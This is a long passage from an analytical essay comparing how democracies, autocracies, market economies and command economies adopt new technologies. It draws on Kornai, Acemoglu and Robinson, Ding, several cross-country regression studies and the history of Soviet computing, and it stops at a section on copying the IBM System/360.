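A firm may know that a machine would pay for itself but have nothing to gain from buying it. Kornai's best-known idea, the soft budget constraint, explains how this can happen. He developed it in the 1970s from his study of state-owned firms in Hungary. A firm has a hard budget constraint if it must cover its costs from its sales and closes when it can't. The constraint is soft if its managers can expect someone, usually the state, to cover the losses, whether through a subsidy, a tax break, a loan that the bank doesn't expect back or permission to charge more.

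Suppose a new loom would save a mill 2 million a year, but installing it would stop production for two months and might go wrong. With hard budgets, a mill that delays will eventually face a rival that has the loom and charges less. It must then buy the loom or lose its customers to firms that have it, and the technology spreads either way. With soft budgets, a mill that delays gets a larger subsidy, while one that installs the loom may have its subsidy cut by 2 million. In that case, its managers gain nothing from the risk and would have done better to spend the time lobbying the ministry.

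Firms with soft budgets still buy machines. Kornai observed that socialist managers always wanted more investment, because a new plant made their firms bigger and the state bore the loss if it failed. But the managers lacked a reason to use the machines well, and the way the state paid Soviet managers also discouraged them from disrupting production.

Governments find it hard to keep a promise to rescue nobody, as the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin explained in 1995. Suppose a state bank has put 10 million into a project that is going badly, and another 5 million would produce something worth 6 million. The first 10 million is gone either way, so the bank does better to spend the extra 5 million, even though the whole project will cost 15 million and return 6. Managers who expect to be rescued will propose bad projects. A small private lender may not have the extra 5 million,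 and other lenders are wary of a project they haven't watched, so the project shuts down. This risk makes managers more careful.

In this account, decentralized lenders are strict because each has little money, but this also stops some good projects that are slow. That gives some support to the claim that a patient state can finance projects that markets won't. The account also applies to democracies, whose governments have rescued many banks and carmakers.

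### Rulers who fear losing power

*Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) argues that rulers may block a useful technology, even though growth would give them more to tax, because the technology can make it easier for others to replace them. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the political replacement effect.

New technology can weaken a ruler by enriching a rival group, as factories enriched the middle classes of nineteenth-century Europe. It can also make it harder for him to know where trouble will come from. Suppose he has 10,000 soldiers and knows that only two of his ten provinces are restive. He can post 5,000 soldiers in each of those two. If industry then creates new towns, workers and grievances, he may have to spread his army over all ten provinces, with 1,000 soldiers in each.

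Owners who would lose money from a new technology also lobby against it, but Acemoglu and Robinson think this matters less than the loss of power. A group that keeps its power can use that power to claim a share of the gains. They point out that Britain's landed aristocracy supported industrialization, even though it lowered land values, because the aristocracy kept its political position.

In their model, a ruler can adopt or block a technology that would multiply output by α, and citizens then decide whether to replace him. Replacing him costs *z* (as a share of output) if he has blocked the technology and *z′* if he has adopted it. Adoption causes turbulence, so *z′* tends to be lower than *z*. A new ruler always adopts. Citizens therefore remove a ruler who has blocked the technology if removing him costs less than the technology would add to output (*z* < α − 1). If he has adopted it,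 they already have the gain, so they remove him only if *z′* < 0. The cost can be negative because a ruler may be so incompetent that the country is better off without him.

The table below gives an example with invented numbers for a technology that raises output by 10 percent (α = 1.1). The cost of removing the ruler is equally likely to be anywhere in the range shown, and adopting the technology halves the average cost.

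| Ruler's hold on power | Cost of removal if he blocks (% of output) | Chance he falls if he blocks | Cost of removal if he adopts (% of output) | Chance he falls if he adopts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | -50 to 50 | 60% | -50 to 50 | 50% |
| Middling | 10 to 110 | 0% | -20 to 80 | 20% |
| Strong | 50 to 150 | 0% | 0 to 100 | 0% |

The weak ruler adopts new technology because blocking it makes him more likely to fall. The strong ruler also adopts it, since he is safe either way and can tax a larger economy. The ruler in the middle blocks it, because adoption would give him 10 percent more output to tax but also a one-in-five chance of losing everything.

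Rulers therefore tend to block new technology when their hold on power is only partly secure, not simply because they are authoritarian. Acemoglu and Robinson add that rulers block more when power is very profitable, for instance because they own land worked by serfs, and less when a foreign enemy might exploit their country's backwardness.

Acemoglu and Robinson compare manufacturing per head in nineteenth-century Europe, using an index in which Britain in 1900 is 100. Between 1800 and 1913, Britain rose from 16 to 115 and Germany from 8 to 85, while Austria-Hungary rose only from 7 to 32 and Russia from 6 to 20. They argue that the aristocracies of Britain and Germany felt secure, whereas those of Russia and Austria-Hungary feared being replaced. Gerschenkron, who had credited the state with driving late industrialization, later wrote that Austria's rulers saw railways as "carriers of the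 dreaded revolution". Russia's government also resisted railways at first and changed course after losing the Crimean War. The state behind Witte's lending program had therefore earlier held industry back, and the revolution of 1905 suggests that its fear had been reasonable.

This model is hard to use as an argument for democracy, because Germany industrialized quickly even though its emperor chose the government and voters could not remove it. The evidence for the model is also thin. It covers only four countries, and it is hard to measure how secure an aristocracy felt a century ago. Historians who know that Germany industrialized quickly may too readily conclude that its landowners felt secure.

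### Ding's theory of general-purpose technologies

Hayek and Kornai explain why one firm adopts a machine and another doesn't. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding asks what happens to whole countries, especially great powers, when a major technology arrives.

He argues against the theory of leading sectors, which many international relations scholars have relied on. In that theory, a country rises by dominating a new, fast-growing industry, such as cotton textiles or chemicals. The country invents first, keeps its lead and earns near-monopoly profits. Governments that accept the theory spend heavily on research and try to stop their best ideas from leaking abroad.

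Ding thinks this misses the technologies that matter most, the general-purpose ones. These have many uses, keep improving, and lead to further inventions in the industries that adopt them. No country can monopolize something with so many uses, so rivals usually have access to much the same technology. The country that spreads it through the most industries pulls ahead. The gains come from ordinary firms across the economy, and they arrive late because those firms first have to reorganize.

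Ding illustrates the difference by comparing AI with electric cars. Advances in AI are changing how companies make and run electric cars, but advances in electric cars are not changing AI. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he says he therefore expects China's lead in electric cars to do less for its long-term growth than many people think.

Ding writes that ordinary engineers matter more for diffusion than "heroic inventors". For thousands of firms to use an invention, someone has to turn the inventor's techniques into standard methods that competent people can learn at school. Firms can then hire people with the skill instead of working it out themselves. Ding calls the schools, courses and professional bodies that do this a country's "skill infrastructure".

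These institutions also connect the people who improve a technology with those who use it. The makers of a machine can't design it for uses they have never heard of, and users won't rebuild their factories around a machine that doesn't yet suit them, so each side may wait for the other. Engineers who trained together, read the same journals and move between firms help to end the wait by carrying information in both directions.

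A ministry could also open engineering schools, so nothing so far requires a market economy. Ding uses decentralization to explain why some countries build better skill infrastructure than others. He told The New Bazaar that American universities adapted well to each new technology because they set their own courses and could experiment and respond to local needs. Japan's education ministry tried to control the software curriculum from the center. He told China Leadership Monitor that top-down methods may help to spread high-speed rail, but that a general-purpose technology reaches small and medium-sized firms only through market forces. He cites the Soviet Union as a country without those forces that pioneered inventions but spread them slowly.

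### Three industrial revolutions

Ding tests his theory on the three past industrial revolutions, which he associates with the steam engine, electricity and the computer. He finds that Britain's advantage in the first was that an unusually large number of ordinary people understood applied mechanics. Britain had no advantage in great inventors, since France also produced many of the major breakthroughs. Mechanics' institutes held evening lectures, and associations of engineers put scientists in touch with factory owners. Machinery spread beyond cotton into many other trades.

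In a 2025 interview with the Brussels think tank ECIPE, he said that the book is about how technology gave Britain its lead in productivity, if technology was what drove the country's rise. It is not meant to explain everything about that rise.

The United States overtook Britain during the second industrial revolution, between about 1870 and 1913. Leading-sector theorists would have expected Germany to do so, since it dominated the chemical industry and had better scientists, and ambitious American chemists went there for their doctorates. According to a New Yorker summary of Ding's book, American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the relevant innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and automobiles, the industries usually credited for America's success. Ding attributes the American lead to the training of many more mechanical engineers and the spread of machine tools and interchangeable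 parts from one industry to the next. The United States also applied basic chemical processes across many industries, while Germany's lead stayed concentrated.

Japan is the most useful case because it clearly contradicts leading-sector theory. By the 1980s Japanese firms were ahead in consumer electronics and in important parts of the semiconductor industry, and many American commentators expected Japan to become the world's leading economy. Instead, its productivity growth stalled in the 1990s. To explain this, Ding separates the industries that produced computers and communications equipment from those that used a lot of it. In the first group, total factor productivity (output after allowing for the amount of labor and capital used) grew about as fast in Japan as in the United States. Japan fell far behind in the second group, where service firms had not learned to use computers despite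 the country's success in making them.

The split is strong evidence that diffusion was the problem, but weaker evidence that a shortage of software engineers caused it. The soft budget constraint is a rival explanation. Ricardo Caballero, Takeo Hoshi and Anil Kashyap found in 2008 that large Japanese banks had kept lending to insolvent firms, which they called zombies. Industries with many zombies had lower productivity, and healthy firms in them invested less. Both explanations may be right, since a firm that survives on rescue loans has little reason to hire programmers.

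These cases compare market economies with one another, not democracies with authoritarian states or market economies with command economies. Every country that Ding studies closely relied mostly on prices and private firms. The United States and Japan were both democracies, while most British adults couldn't vote during the first industrial revolution, and imperial Germany had an elected parliament that couldn't choose the government. The cases can show that some market economies spread technology faster than others. Ding's claim that command economies are slower still relies on the Soviet example, which he treats only briefly in these interviews.

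### A test across more countries

The book also has a statistical chapter that examines whether countries that train more software engineers put computers to wider use, covering a wider set of countries than the great powers. In a roundtable on the book in the journal Asia Policy (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025, *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*), Daniel Drezner considers the quantitative evidence a strength, and Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen say the chapter assesses how well the theory generalizes.

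Such a test covers only one part of the theory, the link from skills to diffusion. Even there, causation may run both ways, because a country with many computers needs more software engineers. Rich countries also tend to have more computers and more engineers. Even a perfect result would not show whether skill infrastructure depends on elections, private ownership or neither.

### Objections from reviewers

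The Asia Policy reviewers mostly accept that diffusion matters more than being first, but they disagree with Ding about what causes diffusion or want him to explain it more fully.

Wei and Solingen complain that Ding's book doesn't say in advance which institutions count as good skill infrastructure. If the only sign of good institutions is that the technology spread, the theory can't be proven wrong. Ding concedes that he gives no exact recipe. He says the form has changed over time, from evening lectures for mechanics to university degrees in computer science, and only the function of widening and standardizing engineering knowledge has stayed the same. This describes the past fairly but doesn't fully answer the complaint, because someone comparing two countries today still has to guess which one's schools serve that function.

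Drezner objects that Ding's theory leaves out politics, since spreading a technology creates winners and losers and somebody has to decide who bears the losses. Ding replies that the benefits of diffusion go to many people in small amounts, while the benefits of favoring one industry go to a few who will fight for them. He suggests that decentralized systems might respond better to changing demand for skills and so build better institutions, but he leaves this for others to investigate. He is more confident in his interviews, where he credits America's decentralized universities outright, but his more tentative roundtable version is safer to rely on. Wei and Solingen ask directly whether democracies and autocracies respond differently to a new technology, and Ding doesn't take up the question in his reply.

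The historian Victor Seow notes that governments in Ding's cases design curricula and restructure institutions to help a technology spread, which complicates any use of the book as an argument against government. A state that builds hundreds of technical colleges does a lot to spread technology, even if it doesn't tell factories what to make.

David Kang disputes the Japanese case, arguing that Japan had too few people to match the American economy and later fell behind because its politicians wouldn't carry out needed reforms. Japan's economy grew by just under 1 percent a year between 1990 and 2019. Ding answers that he measures power by economic size and efficiency together, not by population. In the early 1990s Japan reached about 85 percent of American output per head and 71 percent of total American output, so the challenge was real. Ding is more convincing on population, which can't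 explain why computer-using industries did so much worse than computer-making ones. Kang's point about reforms is harder to dismiss, since reform and the spread of computers may have failed together.

Drezner also doubts that the theory can guide policy, because nobody can be sure which new technology will turn out to be general-purpose. Ding agrees that prediction is difficult. His book gives the example of nanotechnology, which people had high hopes for 20 or 25 years ago, though he told The New Bazaar that it may yet make a comeback. But he suggests ways to guess better, such as counting how many fields produce patents that cite a technology. Patents that cite machine learning come from a much wider range of fields than those that cite biotechnology.

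Finally, the effects take decades. Drezner says that few politicians will invest in something that pays off long after they leave office. Ding thinks they sometimes do, and cites the training programs in the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 American law that mainly subsidizes chip factories. He adds that governments can at least use the theory to see what to avoid, such as turning away Chinese students who would add to America's supply of AI engineers.

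The delay also limits what we can conclude about speed from the theory. Ding expects AI to take decades to change the whole economy. He acknowledges the argument that AI could shorten the delay by improving itself, but expects that firms will still need people to deploy and monitor the systems and to reorganize their work. His evidence is about which country is ahead after a generation, so we can't use it to judge which government could finish one large project in two years.

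### Do industrial revolutions need democracy?

Stanford researchers Di Guo and Chenggang Xu (2026) make a much stronger claim than Ding. In *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*, they write that no industrial revolution has ever emerged outside advanced democratic capitalism, and that this is no accident.

They accept that a party-state can mobilize huge resources and produce individual successes, such as Sputnik or the AI company DeepSeek. But they think an industrial revolution needs a long series of inventions that build on each other, which requires secure property, independent courts, investors who take risks and open debate. They also stress demand. High American wages give firms a reason to automate, whereas China suffers from weak demand, falling prices and "chronic soft budget constraints". They blame the party for weak demand because the state controls resources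 that would otherwise go to households and entrepreneurs.

DeepSeek is an odd example of state mobilization, since a private hedge fund financed it. The historical claim also holds up better for capitalism than for democracy. The countries where past industrial revolutions began had market economies, but Britain industrialized before most of its people could vote, and Germany, where the emperor chose the government, was a leader in the electrical and chemical industries of the second revolution. A handful of cases can't separate the effect of elections from that of wealth, which Guo and Xu also consider indispensable. The claim is also about where revolutions began rather than how fast other countries adopted the new technologies.

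China's recent record is the main evidence against the idea that decentralized market economies spread technology faster. Chatham House's *China's 'smart authoritarianism' has upended ideas about autocracies' limitations* (2025) says that 20 years ago few observers expected China to become a serious technological rival to the United States, because they assumed authoritarian countries couldn't innovate. The Communist Party has kept political control while Chinese firms have reached the frontier in some industries. In *How China achieved innovation without freedom* (2025), the political scientist Jennifer Lind suggests that other "smart authoritarians", such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, may find the model appealing.

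Acemoglu and Robinson would expect a secure ruler to welcome new technology, so China's success fits their theory better than Guo and Xu's. It is weaker evidence against Ding's theory, which is about how technology spreads, because Lind and Chatham House are writing about innovation. Ding argued that the Soviet Union also had impressive inventions but failed to spread them.

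## What do cross-country studies of technology adoption find?

China and the Soviet Union are only two cases, so economists and political scientists have also compared many countries over long periods. They find that democracies have, on average, had a small advantage in spreading technology. The advantage varies widely by technology, and for some it disappears or reverses.

Most of these studies use regression, a statistical method that estimates how much an outcome changes with one factor when the others stay the same. This estimate is the factor's coefficient.

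### Paying politicians to block a new technology

Producers of an old technology lose customers when a better one arrives, so they may pay politicians to hold it back. *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2005) models this process and tests the model. The politicians in it don't care about the technology itself and will block it if paid enough, whereas the rulers Acemoglu and Robinson describe block a technology because they fear losing power.

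The model has three periods. Only the old technology exists in the first. A better one arrives in the second, and by the third its makers have learned to produce it so cheaply that nothing can stop it from replacing the old one. The old producers can therefore gain at most one extra period of profit. To get it, they must persuade politicians in the first period to pass a rule that makes the new technology more expensive.

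Such a rule won't help them if the new technology is much better than the old one, because people will buy it anyway. Suppose canal owners want a rule that would double the cost of railway equipment. Write *d* for the output of the new equipment relative to the same amount of old equipment, and α for how strongly output rises when a firm adds more equipment. Transport firms will choose the railway despite the rule if

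*d* × (1/2)^α ≥ 1

With α = 0.5, a railway at least 41 percent more productive than the canal (*d* ≥ 1.41) will spread at once, and the canal owners will have no reason to lobby.

If the railway is only 20 percent more productive, the rule will keep the canals in business for another period, and their owners will offer money for it. Politicians will accept only if the payment covers what the rule costs them:

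payment ≥ 2 × *b* × (1 − β) + *S*

Here *b* is the value to them of one period in office, β is their chance of staying in office after passing the rule, and *S* is the cost of getting it past the courts and other institutions. The 2 appears because two periods remain. The table below gives an example with invented numbers, in millions. It assumes a 30 percent chance that voters will remove politicians who pass the rule, and no such risk for an autocrat.

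| | Democracy | Autocracy |
|---|---|---|
| Canal owners' profit from the delay | 10 | 10 |
| Value of one period in office | 10 | 10 |
| Expected loss from being voted out | 6 | 0 |
| Cost of getting past the courts | 5 | 5 |
| Smallest payment politicians will accept | 11 | 5 |
| Does the rule pass? | No | Yes |

Elections alone don't guarantee this result. If the democracy's courts were weaker and the cost of getting past them fell from 5 to 3, its politicians would accept 9, and the canal owners would pay it.

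Comin and Hobijn illustrate the model with China's railways. In the second half of the nineteenth century, China was an autocracy with a Polity score of -6. Railways there competed with boats, which carried coal from the mines and the rice that people paid as tribute. Boat owners and the officials who profited from the rice shipments fought the railways. Opponents blew up bridges, and officials refused building permits or insisted on Chinese-made parts. By the end of the century, China had 829 kilometers of track. Portugal, with almost the same Polity score and about a hundredth of China's area, had nearly three times as much. Comin and Hobijn class Portugal as a country without navigable rivers, so railways faced no canal lobby, and the government gave builders tax breaks and land on good terms. The comparison is suggestive, but China was also poorer, and its government feared that railways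 would help foreign powers.

Their other case is Japan under military control between 1932 and 1945. A law let the government limit output in major industries, and established producers with older machines lobbied the government to apply it to theirs. From late 1935, cotton mills had to leave newly installed spindles idle more of the time than old ones. This counts against the command view, because the government had the power to direct industry, and owners of outdated machines persuaded it to use that power for their benefit. Producers also won limits on foreign investment in telecommunications. Japan had just caught up with France in telephones per head, then fell behind again and did not close the gap until 1960, though the war must explain part of that.

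### Twenty technologies in 23 countries

To test the model more widely, Comin and Hobijn used data on 20 technologies in 23 industrial countries between 1788 and 2001. They searched historical studies for how much better each technology was, in its early decades, than the one before it. The telegraph cut the time to send a page from Chicago to New York from ten days to five minutes, so they counted it as having no close competitor. The telephone was only about three times as productive as the telegraph, so they counted it as having one. They also counted steamships, cars, trucks, aircraft and mobile phones as having close competitors, but not Bessemer steel, personal computers or industrial robots.

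The model predicts that institutions should affect technologies with close competitors more than others, and the data support this. Comin and Hobijn found that each extra point on a 0-to-10 democracy scale improved the spread of technologies with close competitors by 0.10 to 0.16 more than it improved the spread of the rest, measured mostly in logarithms of the amount in use. This comparison helps rule out some other explanations. For example, if democracies were simply better governed, they should have been ahead in both groups.

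Comparing regimes requires the total effect, however, which is less favorable to democracy. For technologies without a close competitor, each additional point on the democracy scale was associated with slower diffusion (a coefficient of -0.08 to -0.12). For technologies with a close competitor, adding the two estimates gives a total of only 0.02 to 0.04 per point. Among countries with similar incomes and schooling, more democratic ones therefore spread radical technologies more slowly and the others barely faster.

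Comin and Hobijn treat the negative result as irrelevant to their test and don't explain it. The result fits the command view, since several of the radical technologies were in steel and rail, which governments preparing for war wanted. But it could also come from holding income constant. If democracy makes a country richer and richer countries buy more machines, controlling for income removes part of democracy's positive effect on adoption.

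The difference between the two groups also shrank when Comin and Hobijn compared each country only with its own past. The extra effect of democracy fell from 0.13 to 0.05 and was no longer statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced it. Their result for legislatures held up better. Technologies with close competitors spread more slowly where the legislature could act independently of the executive, perhaps because lobbyists need to persuade fewer people. An independent legislature is normally a mark of democracy, so democratic institutions can have opposing effects on adoption.

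Comin and Hobijn conclude that lobbying accounts for about half of the variation in the spread of technologies that have close competitors. That figure combines the effects of democracy, military rule, courts and legislatures, so it is weak evidence about the effect of democracy alone. Their sample leaves out the Soviet Union and China, and military regimes make up only about 2 percent of it.

### The internet

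The internet should be hard for authoritarian states to accept, because it gives citizens uncensored information and helps them organize. The political scientist Helen Milner tested this in *The Digital Divide* (2006) with data on about 190 countries from 1991 to 2001. She reports that in 2000, 12 percent of people in democracies were online on average, compared with 2 percent in autocracies. She counted a country as a democracy if its Polity score was 6 or more, so her autocracies include mixed regimes.

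| Countries in 2000 | Share online in democracies | Share online in autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Middle income | 6% | 2% |
| High income | nearly 30% | 17% |
| All | 12% | 2% |

Much of the sixfold gap was due to wealth, since democracies were richer on average. Within income groups, democracies had about 1.7 to 3 times as many people online.

Milner then used regression to compare each country with its own past, controlling for income, population, urbanization and the worldwide growth of the internet. A Polity score one point higher was associated with about 3 percent more internet users per head the following year, so a ten-point rise would correspond to roughly a third more users. Two other measures of democracy gave similar results. Some earlier studies had found a weaker relationship. Milner notes that when Pippa Norris controlled for economic development,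 the effect of democracy on the share of people online faded away.

Authoritarian governments had many ways to slow the spread of the internet. Jordan taxed it heavily and told its telephone monopoly to keep prices high, and fewer than 30,000 Jordanians were online around 2000. Cuba allowed only a few public institutions to connect. China filtered websites and employed police to monitor e-mail, which made the internet less attractive to users and therefore to potential investors. Milner argues that democracies can more credibly promise investors not to do such things, because leaders who broke the promise would probably lose office.

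She also measured the number of internet hosts, which are computers with an active address on the network. Here too, a one-point higher Polity score was associated with about 3 percent more hosts. These counts are a useful check because they came from an automated survey of the internet, so governments could not inflate them. However, the survey assigned hosts to countries by their web addresses, which sometimes gave the wrong country.

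One of her results doesn't fit the market view. Privatizing the telephone industry was associated with slightly fewer internet users and had no clear effect on the number of hosts. But this result covers only one kind of market reform in one industry, and the benefits may have appeared after the period her data cover.

*Internet diffusion and regime type* (Stier 2017) compared countries separately for each year from 1996 to 2013. Democracies led in internet adoption at first, but autocracies caught up considerably, and by 2013 the difference was no longer significant. Monarchies even did better than democracies. Stier argues that autocracies adopt the internet at comparable rates once its economic benefits outweigh the risk that it will bring democracy. Milner had described the same dilemma in China, whose leaders wanted the internet for economic growth but feared its use by opponents.

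The catch-up may also have happened simply because a country where almost everyone is online can't add many more users, which tends to close the gap between leaders and followers whoever governs them. User counts also don't measure whether the internet is filtered or open. Still, Stier's finding shows that a ruler's fear of a technology can fade with time. Governments have learned to filter the internet and use it for surveillance, which makes it less dangerous to them than Milner's theory suggests.

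### Rivalry between states

Governments may also promote technology because they fear each other. Milner and Solstad (2021), in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that a government will overrule the opponents of a new technology when falling behind could leave the country open to attack or coercion. They expect technology to spread faster worldwide when power is divided among many states, because each then has more rivals.

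To test this, they used data on 20 technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. They measured the yearly growth in units per head and dropped a technology once it became outdated. They measured the division of power with an index based on each country's share of the world's population, urban population, soldiers, military spending, iron and steel output and energy use.

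Technology units per head grew by an average of 4.26 percent a year. When the index of concentration was one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) lower, growth was 5.6 percent. Changes in concentration also helped to predict later changes in technology growth, but changes in technology growth did not help to predict later changes in concentration, which suggests that rivalry comes first.

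Regime type had a smaller effect than rivalry. The coefficient on the Polity score is 0.001 per point, so a country ten points more democratic added units about one percentage point faster each year. Milner and Solstad rounded the coefficient to three decimal places, so the estimate could be from about half a point to one and a half points a year. After twenty years, that would leave the more democratic country with between 10 and 35 percent more units per head than an otherwise similar one. This advantage is real but much smaller than the differences between rich and poor countries. Raising the Polity score by one standard deviation, about seven points, would raise growth by roughly 0.7 percentage points, about half the effect of rivalry.

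The Polity result is less certain than one might expect from more than 80,000 observations, for three reasons. First, Milner and Solstad wanted to explain worldwide waves of adoption and included regime type only as a control. Their equation has no separate term for each country, so the Polity coefficient may pick up other lasting differences between countries, such as better schools. Second, a country's Polity score is the same for all 20 technologies, but their method treats each technology in each country as separate evidence, which exaggerates precision. Third, their main equation explains only about 9 percent of the variation in yearly growth.

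The estimate may also be too low, because measuring growth in percentages makes adoption look faster in countries that start with few machines, and many of these have been poor and authoritarian.

Milner and Solstad also describe how Sweden got its railways. For more than 25 years, its parliament had rejected proposals for state funding, and attempts to build with private money had failed. The Crimean War broke out in October 1853 between Russia and several other powers. Parliament soon agreed to large public investments, and Johan August Gripenstedt, who later became finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. The government gave a naval officer, Nils Ericson, wide powers to plan the main lines. By the early 1870s, railways took almost 15 percent of government revenue.

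This mobilization had the central direction that advocates of the command view recommend. But the same Swedish institutions had blocked the railways for decades, so the change came from a foreign threat. If rivalry matters as much as Milner and Solstad believe, a threatened government of any type may move faster than a secure one. One country's experience can't prove this, and Sweden's new prosperity or cheaper locomotives could also have helped change minds.

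### Health, farming and infrastructure

An average over 20 technologies can hide large differences between them. Okada and Samreth (2020), in *Do political regimes matter for technology diffusion?*, grouped 104 technologies by type and studied their diffusion in 137 countries between 1901 and 2000. Democracy was associated with wider diffusion of health and farming technologies. They found no effect of regime type on the diffusion of infrastructure, general technologies or technologies specific to other sectors.

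A likely explanation is that vaccines, clinics and better seeds benefit many ordinary people, whose votes matter only in a democracy. A dictator still has reason to build a railway or power station, because it can bring him prestige, money or military strength. The abstract reports no test of this explanation, and others are possible. For example, healthier populations may be better able to sustain a democracy.

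The result seems to conflict with Milner and Solstad's. Their 20 technologies include railways and electricity, and they left out most of the medical procedures in the data, yet they still found a small democratic advantage. The two studies cover different periods and may measure diffusion differently. Given how small the advantage was, the most cautious reading is that regime type makes little difference to infrastructure. That matters for the dispute between command and markets, because a state's ability to override landowners should help most with power grids and telephone lines. Authoritarian states don't seem to have gained much from that ability on average. Democracies haven't clearly gained from their supposed advantage in spreading general technologies either, although Okada and Samreth's "general" category may not match what Ding means by general-purpose technologies.

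Cervellati, Naghavi and Toubal (2014), in *Trade Liberalization, Democratization and Technology Adoption*, found that democracy's effect on technology adoption depends on a country's economic policy. They followed individual industries from 1980 to 2000, as countries opened to trade and became democratic at different times. Opening to trade sped up adoption when a country also democratized. Their theory predicts that doing only one of the two may slow adoption.

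If they are right, regime type and economic policy can't be judged separately. A study that asks only whether democracies adopt faster would mix countries where democracy came with open markets and countries where it didn't. China challenges the theory because it opened to trade from 1978 without becoming democratic and adopted foreign technology quickly. One exception doesn't overturn an average, but China is a large one and matters most to this debate.

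### Dictators' statistics and other problems

Researchers get many of their counts of telephones, tractors and steel from governments, and authoritarian governments have more freedom to exaggerate. The economist Luis Martínez tested whether they do so by comparing official growth figures with satellite images of lights at night, which should brighten as an economy grows. For the same increase in light, more authoritarian countries reported a larger rise in GDP. The gap was smaller for parts of GDP that outsiders can check, which suggests that governments were inflating the figures.

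Such exaggeration could bias the adoption studies in either direction. If a ministry reports tractors that don't work or don't exist, its country seems to adopt faster than it does. If it inflates GDP, the country seems to adopt more slowly, because Comin and Hobijn measure trucks, robots and several other technologies relative to GDP. The problem should be smaller in their data, which cover only 23 industrial countries, than in worldwide data.

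Reverse causation is harder to rule out, because a technology can also change a government. Comin and Hobijn argue that a single technology, such as a new cotton spindle, is unlikely to bring down a regime, and their results hold when they use a country's institutions from five years earlier. Their argument is persuasive for spindles but less so for the internet. Milner assumes that the internet threatens autocrats, so some countries may have become more democratic because their citizens were online. She used the previous year's Polity score, which reduces the problem only slightly.

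An absolute monarchy, a one-party state and a military junta can also all score near the bottom of the Polity scale. Stier found that monarchies were ahead of democracies, while Comin and Hobijn found that military regimes were well behind other governments in spreading technologies with close competitors. An average over all autocracies may therefore not describe any of them. Hymans similarly found that bomb projects varied more among dictatorships than between dictatorships and democracies.

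The data in all these studies predate modern AI, ending in 2000 for Okada and Samreth, 2008 for Milner and Solstad, and 2013 for Stier. They also cover only technologies that succeeded, so they miss the losses when a state orders its factories to adopt the wrong machine. This omission probably makes central command look better than it is.

None of the regressions by Milner, by Comin and Hobijn, or by Milner and Solstad includes a measure of whether an economy is market-based or centrally planned, so they can offer evidence about elections but very little about central planning.

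## Why did the Soviet Union fall behind in computing?

The Soviet Union, an authoritarian state with a command economy, had first-rate mathematicians and engineers and built its first computers almost as early as Britain and the United States. Yet by 1970 it had fewer than a tenth as many computers in use as the United States. Since the cross-country regressions leave out central planning, this history is some of the best evidence of how a command economy uses a general-purpose technology.

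### The early machines

Sergei Lebedev's team in Kiev began building the MESM computer in 1948 and had it running in 1951, three years after the first stored-program computer ran at Manchester. Goodman's *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (1979) ranks it as the first stored-program computer in continental Europe. In 1953 the Soviet Union became the third country to put a computer into serial production. By then it had also finished the much larger BESM, which was less powerful than NORC, a giant machine IBM built for the US Navy, but comparable to it in some ways.

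Goodman considers it something of a myth that Stalin suppressed computing as he had suppressed genetics, though this is a popular explanation for why the Soviet Union fell behind. Communist ideologists did call cybernetics, the study of control in machines, living things and societies, a "pseudoscience" in the early 1950s, according to Kitov and Kitova, whose fathers were pioneers of Soviet computing. But the ideological opposition that Goodman takes seriously was to the use of mathematics in economic planning, which indirectly discouraged planners from using computers.

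At first both superpowers used computers mainly for scientific and engineering calculations. They diverged in the late 1950s, when American companies found that computers could also keep accounts, write paychecks and track stock. The companies had not foreseen this use and had badly underestimated demand in their forecasts. But firms such as IBM and Burroughs had sold office machines for years, so they already had the salesmen, repair staff and customers for business computers. The Soviet Union had no comparable industry. It also put more effort into analog computers, which represent numbers as voltages and suited many engineering problems but handled text and records poorly.

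The BESM-6, which entered production in the second half of the 1960s, was the best of the homegrown machines. *A Tale of the Mirror World, Part 2*, a history of Soviet computing, puts the fastest American computers of the day at only a little over twice its speed. Goodman rates it lower, comparing its processor with that of an older American model, but still judges it ten times as powerful as any other Soviet computer in serial production before 1973. But the processor could rarely work at full speed. The CIA's *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971) reports that the BESM-6 had too little memory, no magnetic disks, poor tape drives and slow input and output equipment. The Moscow factory had made only 32 by the end of 1970.

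The CIA's analysts thought the logical design of Soviet computers "rather good". They found the worst weaknesses in mass production and in what they called mass utilization, meaning training, installation, maintenance and software. Soviet industry had dozens of models in production, mostly in batches of about 20, though the analysts had expected a command economy at least to standardize its products and make them in long runs. Workers built one model, the Ural-2, largely by hand, and no two machines were exactly alike, so a program written for one might not run on another.

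### How large was the gap?

The table below combines the CIA's production estimates with two counts of computers in use. The January 1970 count comes from *A Tale of the Mirror World*, and the later one comes from the Time magazine article *Soviet Union*.

| Period | What is counted | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955–69 | Computers produced | 5,200 | 90,000 |
| January 1970 | Computers in use | 5,500 | 62,500 |
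| 1970 | Computers produced that year | 800 | 16,000 |
| Later in the 1970s | Computers in use | 22,000 | 300,000 |

In January 1970 the Soviet Union had about 23 computers per million people, fewer than Britain had in 1966, while the United States had about 300. IBM alone built more than 14,000 computers in its 1400 series between 1960 and 1963, nearly three times what the whole Soviet industry made in 15 years. The value of Soviet computer output grew by about 21 percent a year between 1965 and 1969, slightly faster than American output, but from such a small base that the absolute gap kept widening.

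The Soviet figures are rough and probably too low. The CIA estimated them from fragmentary reports, and much military production was secret. Its 1971 memorandum valued Soviet output in 1970 at about 150 million rubles, but a later CIA report used official Soviet statistics that put output in 1971 at 905 million. The official statistics probably cover more kinds of equipment, so the two figures may conflict less than they seem to. Even if the Soviet Union had three times as many computers in 1970 as the count shows, the United States would still have had nearly four times as many as the Soviet Union.

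The Soviet Union and the United States also used their computers differently. The CIA collected reports of about 1,200 Soviet installations, about half of which were in scientific research institutes and only a quarter in production organizations. In the United States, according to Time, three-quarters of computers did commercial work, such as billing credit-card customers.

### Copying the IBM System/360

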